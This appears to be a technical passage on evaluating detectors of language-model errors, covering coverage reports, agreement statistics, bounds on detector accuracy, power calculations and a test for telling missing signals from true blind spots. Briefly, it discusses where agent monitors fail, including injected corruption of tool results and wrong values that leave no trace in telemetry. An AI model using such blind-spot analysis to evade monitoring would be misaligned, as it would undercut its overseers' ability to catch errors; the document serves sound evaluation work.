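Researchers usually check automatic graders against human labels, but labellers agree less when errors are subtle. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, studied unsupported figures and claims in financial summaries written by versions of Mistral 7B. The fine-tuned versions often inserted amounts they had memorised in training, such as "USD 3.3 billion", whatever the source text contained.

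Two people independently labelled 50 outputs from each of four versions. Li and Liu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. Li and Liu then compared their automatic detector with the labels both people agreed on.

| Type of unsupported content | Example | Human agreement (κ) | Share the detector missed | False-alarm rate |
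|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 0.883 | 1.1% | 13.0% |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 0.657 | 46.6% | 3.8% |
| Implied quantity | "revenue increased" | 0.451 | 45.7% | 12.0% |

Some of the annotators' disagreement was about the rules more than the facts, as they differed over whether "USD 3.3 billion" also contains a separate error of the second type, "3.3 billion". The same ambiguity may explain many of the detector's misses. Of its 34 misses of the second type, 32 came from summaries of texts that contained no absolute amounts. The fine-tuned models usually invented currency amounts in those summaries, and the detector may already have flagged those amounts as errors of the first type.

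For implied quantities, the annotators disagreed mostly about whether the source supported the original model's faithful paraphrases, such as "remained stable". Leaving out disputed cases gives the detector a clear target but probably also removes the hardest cases, so the miss rates for subtle errors may be too low. A study can show how much its results depend on the disputed cases by keeping them as a separate group.

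### What a coverage report should contain

A coverage report should state how many errors of each type the test contained and how many the detector caught at a fixed threshold. Evaluators should choose that threshold using answers outside the test. The invented example below covers 1,000 answers by one model in one domain.

| Group | Replies | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, samples agree | 120 | 30 | 25% |
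| Wrong, samples differ | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Refusals | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Correct, samples agree | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| Correct, samples differ | 100 | 52 | 52% |

The detector's overall recall is 98/200, or 49%, and its false-alarm rate is 70/700, or 10%. Counting refusals as errors would raise recall to 63%, even though the detector would catch no more false statements.

Correct answers have no error type, but dividing them by the same property as the errors, in this case whether the samples agree, makes the comparison fairer. When samples agree, the detector flags 25% of wrong answers and 3% of correct ones, so it can distinguish some errors from correct answers. When samples differ, it catches most errors but also flags half of the correct answers.

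These recall figures are less precise for groups with few errors. If a detector flags 30 of 120 errors, its recall is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 33%. If it flags three of 12, recall is still 25%, but the interval widens to about 9% to 53%, so the detector could be missing nearly all such errors or about half.

Errors can also be grouped by other properties, such as token probability or whether rewording the question corrects them. The rewording test needs fewer than the 30 paraphrases that Kim and colleagues used, since they found that labels from about ten largely matched those from all 30. The report should also name the grader, give its error rate on a human-checked sample, and state whether the tested model wrote the errors itself.

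Each model and domain needs its own table, because a pooled table could hide that a detector catches most repeated errors in trivia but almost none in financial summaries.

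## Telling a missing feature from a blind spot

A coverage report lists the errors a detector missed, but it doesn't show whether a better rule could have caught them with the same signals. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if such a rule exists and structural if it doesn't. Much depends on which signals count as available, and Bajaj never specifies the limit. One of Bajaj's examples is a 2023 legal brief in which a New York lawyer cited six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked real, so reading the brief didn't expose them, but searching a legal database would have. The blindness is incidental if the database counts as available and structural if only the brief's text does.

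Bajaj's own example of structural blindness, a bug in a popular library for training language models, has a similar problem. For each token, the library should have used the ratio between the probabilities that two versions of the model gave that token. Under one setting, it used the average ratio for the whole text instead. If three tokens had ratios of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the faulty code used 1.0 for all three. The usual training measurements looked normal, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to find the bug. The training program has the probabilities it needs to calculate those ratios, so the blindness seems incidental rather than structural.

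The definitions also compare a single measured value with the range of healthy values. Suppose a model's samples agree for 75% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Agreement on an answer then falls within the healthy range but is only weak evidence that the answer is right. To measure how much evidence a signal provides, we need its distribution among both correct and wrong answers.

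### How much the signals overlap

Let x stand for everything a detector measures about an answer. P_W(x) is the share of wrong answers with those measurements, and P_C(x) is the share of correct ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

V = ½ Σ |P_W(x) − P_C(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible values of x. V is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

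The invented example below sorts 100 wrong and 100 correct answers by two signals.

| Samples | Token probability | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | High | 50 | 75 |
| Agree | Low | 15 | 10 |
| Differ | High | 15 | 10 |
| Differ | Low | 20 | 5 |

The differences between the last two columns are 25, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, so V is half of 0.50, or 0.25. The best rule flags the three combinations that are more common among wrong answers. It catches 50% of errors and flags 25% of correct answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors it catches and the share of correct answers it passes, is (50% + 75%)/2 = 62.5%. In general,

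best balanced accuracy = (1 + V)/2

*Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026), a paper on identifying how AI systems produced a video, sets up the same two-class problem. A rule has to give the same verdict to answers with the same measurements, so in each row it misjudges either the wrong answers or the correct ones. The best rule misjudges whichever group is smaller in each row, which here makes 50 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 75 mistakes in 200 answers, or 37.5%.

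V also limits AUROC. No rule's recall can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than V, and recall can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, so it can't exceed the area under this ceiling. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) works out that area, which gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + V − V²/2

For V = 0.25, the limit is 0.72, but the best possible ranking of the four combinations in the example has an AUROC of 0.64. The example shows that the expression for the limit gives only an upper bound, although *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) presents it as the AUROC of the best possible detector. The best detector's AUROC is always at least (1 + V)/2, because a rule that only flags or passes each answer can achieve that.

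| V | Best balanced accuracy | Range for the best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.55–0.60 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.63–0.72 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.75–0.88 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.90–0.98 |

### What can raise the limit

In the example, agreement and token probability each have a V of 0.20 alone and reach 0.25 together, so combining signals can help. But no weighted average or classifier that uses only these two measurements can beat 0.25, because flagging answers by its score is still a rule based on x, and the limit covers all such rules. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the random part is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The result Mason and Anand proved about stacks of judges is a special case of this.

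A new measurement can raise V by separating answers that previously looked the same. For example, if a web search contradicts 30 of the 50 wrong answers in the first row and 3 of the 75 correct ones, V rises from 0.25 to 0.52 and the best balanced accuracy from 62.5% to 76%.

More samples of the same kind can also raise V. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* proves this for independent texts from the same source, provided that a single text already carries some evidence. A similar calculation applies to repeated answers. Suppose a model repeats its original answer 99% of the time when it is correct and 90% of the time when it is wrong. V is 0.17 with two extra samples and 0.56 with ten. If the model also repeats wrong answers 99% of the time, V is zero however many samples we draw.

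Sometimes the new measurement comes from data that the detector already had but threw away. Dubey's first monitor reduced the text of each step to 32 numbers. Returning to the full text can reveal errors that don't show up in those numbers, without any further access. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which explains the same mathematics for AI-written text, makes the related point that a better model may find information that a crude detector misses, but no model can recover information that the observation lacks.

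V is less useful for very detailed signals. If x is the full text, V is 1, because a correct answer and a wrong one never have exactly the same text. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is always wrong. The perfect rule would be a list of all true statements, which nobody has. Activations have the same problem, so for both signals it is more useful to test whether a rule fitted on some questions works on others.

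### Why failed detectors don't prove a blind spot

A detector's success on new answers puts a lower limit on V. Rearranging the AUROC formula gives

V ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

so an AUROC of 0.70 implies a V of at least 0.23, apart from sampling error. An AUROC of 0.5 implies only that V is at least 0, which we already knew. A hundred failed detectors provide a hundred such lower limits and no upper limit.

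A detector can fail completely even when V is 1. Suppose every correct answer scores 5, while half of the wrong answers score 1 and half score 9. The AUROC is 0.5, but flagging every score other than 5 separates the answers perfectly. In the milder case of the LLaDA results, average confidence was useless but other features of the same record helped.

Setting an upper limit on V requires either a proof or enough data to estimate both distributions. Estimating them is feasible for the four combinations in the example, but not for thousands of activations. Applying the formula for V directly to a small sample would also be misleading. If every answer has a different score, no wrong answer shares a score with a correct one, so the sample's V is 1 even if the score is pure noise.

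### The test, in order

The six steps below separate errors that the available signals can reveal from errors that they can't.

1. **Label the errors without using the signal under test.** Otherwise the result partly follows from the labels, as it did when Darshan and colleagues sorted errors by agreement and then measured disagreement. Using separate samples for sorting and scoring avoids this.

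2. **Measure each group of errors separately.** Compare every group with the same correct answers. According to Kim and colleagues, most papers on hallucination report a single error rate and rarely check whether an error survives rephrasing. Published averages therefore seldom reveal whether one group lies in a blind spot.

3. **Fit a flexible detector and test it on new questions.** It should be able to learn patterns such as "very low or very high". Related examples need to stay together, so Hegde kept a model's first attempt at a problem and its retry on the same side of the split. Leaving out a whole dataset is stricter. When Darshan and colleagues trained their fullest detector on two datasets and tested it on the third, the average AUROC was 0.748, compared with 0.793 within the same datasets. Two controls are also useful. Shuffling the labels should reduce the detector to chance,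 as it did in their study, and a deliberately planted signal should be easy for it to find.

4. **Check the statistical power.** Work out how strong a signal would have to be for the test to find it with the number of answers available.

5. **Add one level of access at a time.** A natural order is text, repeated samples, token probabilities, activations and outside information. Darshan and colleagues did part of this for LLaDA on PopQA. Agreement between final answers had an AUROC of 0.66, and a full set of consistency measurements had 0.81. The complete detector reached 0.90, but it added the denoising record, features of the question and other information all at once, so we can't tell which of them produced the last gain.

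6. **Try to construct a right and a wrong answer with identical signals.** One such pair proves that no detector using only those signals is perfect. To prove that a whole class of errors is undetectable, the matching cases must also be equally common among wrong and correct answers. If the attempt fails, whatever still differs between the closest pairs may suggest a useful feature.

Success in the third or fifth step shows that at least some of the errors are detectable with the signals used. Only the sixth step can establish a blind spot. If the third and fifth steps fail and the sixth does not establish a blind spot, the question remains unresolved.

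### A power calculation

Chauhan's probes on unanswerable questions illustrate the fourth step. Chauhan trained them on half of Llama's 500 replies and tested them on the other half, which contained 18 replies graded correct and 232 graded wrong. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.6 on this test set. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary between samples of this size:

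SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_W − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_W × n_C)

A is the AUROC, and n_W and n_C are the numbers of wrong and correct answers. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both outscore a random correct one. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that a random wrong answer outscores two random correct ones.

With A = 0.6, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.45. The calculation is then

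SE² = (0.24 + 231 × 0.0686 + 17 × 0.09) / 4,176 = 0.0042

The standard error is 0.065, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.73, so this result can't be distinguished from chance. Chauhan's first probe of this kind scored 0.56, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.68, so it could be worthless or moderately useful.

By the same formula, if a probe's true AUROC were 0.6, this test would distinguish it from chance only about 28% of the time. The true AUROC would have to be about 0.69 for the test to succeed 80% of the time. Collecting more wrong answers would barely help, because with only 18 correct ones the standard error would stay above 0.06. With about 90 correct answers and the same 232 wrong ones, the test would detect a true AUROC of 0.6 about 80% of the time. These estimates are optimistic for a trained probe, because the formula treats the probe as fixed and ignores the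 variation from training it on only 18 correct answers.

Trying several detectors creates the opposite risk, that a useless one will seem to work by luck. Chauhan decided in advance that an AUROC of 0.60 on SelfAware would count as a signal for the probes trained on TriviaQA. That test used all 500 replies, of which 36 were graded correct, so the standard error for a useless probe is about 0.05. Such a probe would reach 0.60 about 2% of the time. With four layers, the chance that at least one does so is up to 9%, so Chauhan's correction for multiple tests matters.

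### Five kinds of error

The table applies the test to five kinds of error from earlier sections.

| Errors | Signals tried | What a new signal recovered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated errors | Disagreement between short answers: AUROC 0.34–0.55 | Denoising record of one answer: AUROC 0.60–0.79 | Close to a blind spot for disagreement; a missing feature where the model's internals are accessible |
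| Unanswerable questions | 15 output scores: AUROC 0.33–0.59 | Probe on layer 8: AUROC 0.63 | Open; probably a missing check on the question |
| Corrupted tool content | Behaviour of the agent: 27% caught | Measurements of the content: 58% caught | Missing feature, at least for injected corruption |
| Plausible wrong values | Telemetry, including measurements of the content | Nothing tested; needs an outside reference | Blind spot for telemetry if wrong values are distributed like right ones |
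| Wrong-plan reasoning | Checks of the solution against itself: 12% of errors flagged, 18.3% of correct solutions | Changing a number in the question: 78% of errors rejected, 45.5% of correct solutions | Missing feature, based on one weak model |

The verdict on **repeated errors** is the best supported, because two kinds of internal measurement reveal some of them. The denoising results imply a V of at least 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the model and dataset. With all its features, Darshan and colleagues' detector scored 0.69 to 0.88 on LLaDA's repeated errors. Only diffusion models have a denoising record, but Tan and colleagues' probes also revealed some repeated errors in ordinary models. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes using gradients to detect what it calls stubborn hallucinations, which recur with high confidence. Gradients measure how quickly one of a model's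 quantities changes when another changes slightly. Calculating them normally requires access to the model's weights, so someone using a commercial model would have to rely on outside sources or other models.

The experiment on unanswerable questions fails at the first step because its labels are based on the wording of the reply and measure only whether the model hedged. Chauhan cites earlier work by Slobodkin and colleagues, who found signs in other models' activations of whether a question had an answer. That finding and GPT-4's ability to recognise many such questions make a missing feature more likely than a blind spot. A convincing test would need many more acceptable replies, and people would have to label each reply as false, unsupported or acceptable.

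For **corrupted tool content**, the evidence was in the record, so the blindness was incidental in Bajaj's sense. Besides the content measurements, Dubey tested a fixed rule that checks whether each result has a form that its tool can return, such as a price in the expected format from a price tool. The rule caught 46% of runs with injected context corruption and flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts its false-alarm rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. It flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the failure. The rule can't catch a wrong result in the right format, and these results don't establish how often it would catch corruption that arises naturally.

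**Plausible wrong values** are the only case here with the kind of construction the sixth step requires. If a faulty tool returns €60 for a €90 hotel, the run can leave the same record as one in which the hotel really costs €60.

Dubey calls such errors undetectable from telemetry "by construction". That is true of each matched pair, but whether it is true of the whole class depends on the fault. If the faulty tool returns the genuine price of a randomly chosen hotel, wrong prices have the same distribution as correct ones, and V is 0. Suppose instead that genuine prices of €60, €90, €120 and €180 are equally common, and the tool halves them to €30, €45, €60 and €90. A monitor that has learned the usual range can flag anything below €60 and catch half of the errors without false alarms. The other half look the same as genuine prices, so catching them would mean flagging correct prices too.

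Hegde's first detector could barely detect wrong-plan reasoning, but changing a number in the question exposed much of it. This test rejected 140 of 180 wrong plans and 122 of 268 correct solutions. The rejection rates differ by 32 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 24 to 41), so V is probably at least 0.24 for these errors. The test needed about one extra generation from the same model and no outside facts. On the 847 problems where both detectors could be evaluated, combining them raised AUROC from 0.740 to 0.773. The 0.773 figure may be slightly too high, because Hegde first examined the weights on the test data.

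Hegde expects a stronger model to cause fewer false alarms because it would answer the changed questions more reliably. But it might also repeat its wrong plans more consistently, in which case the test would miss a larger share of them.
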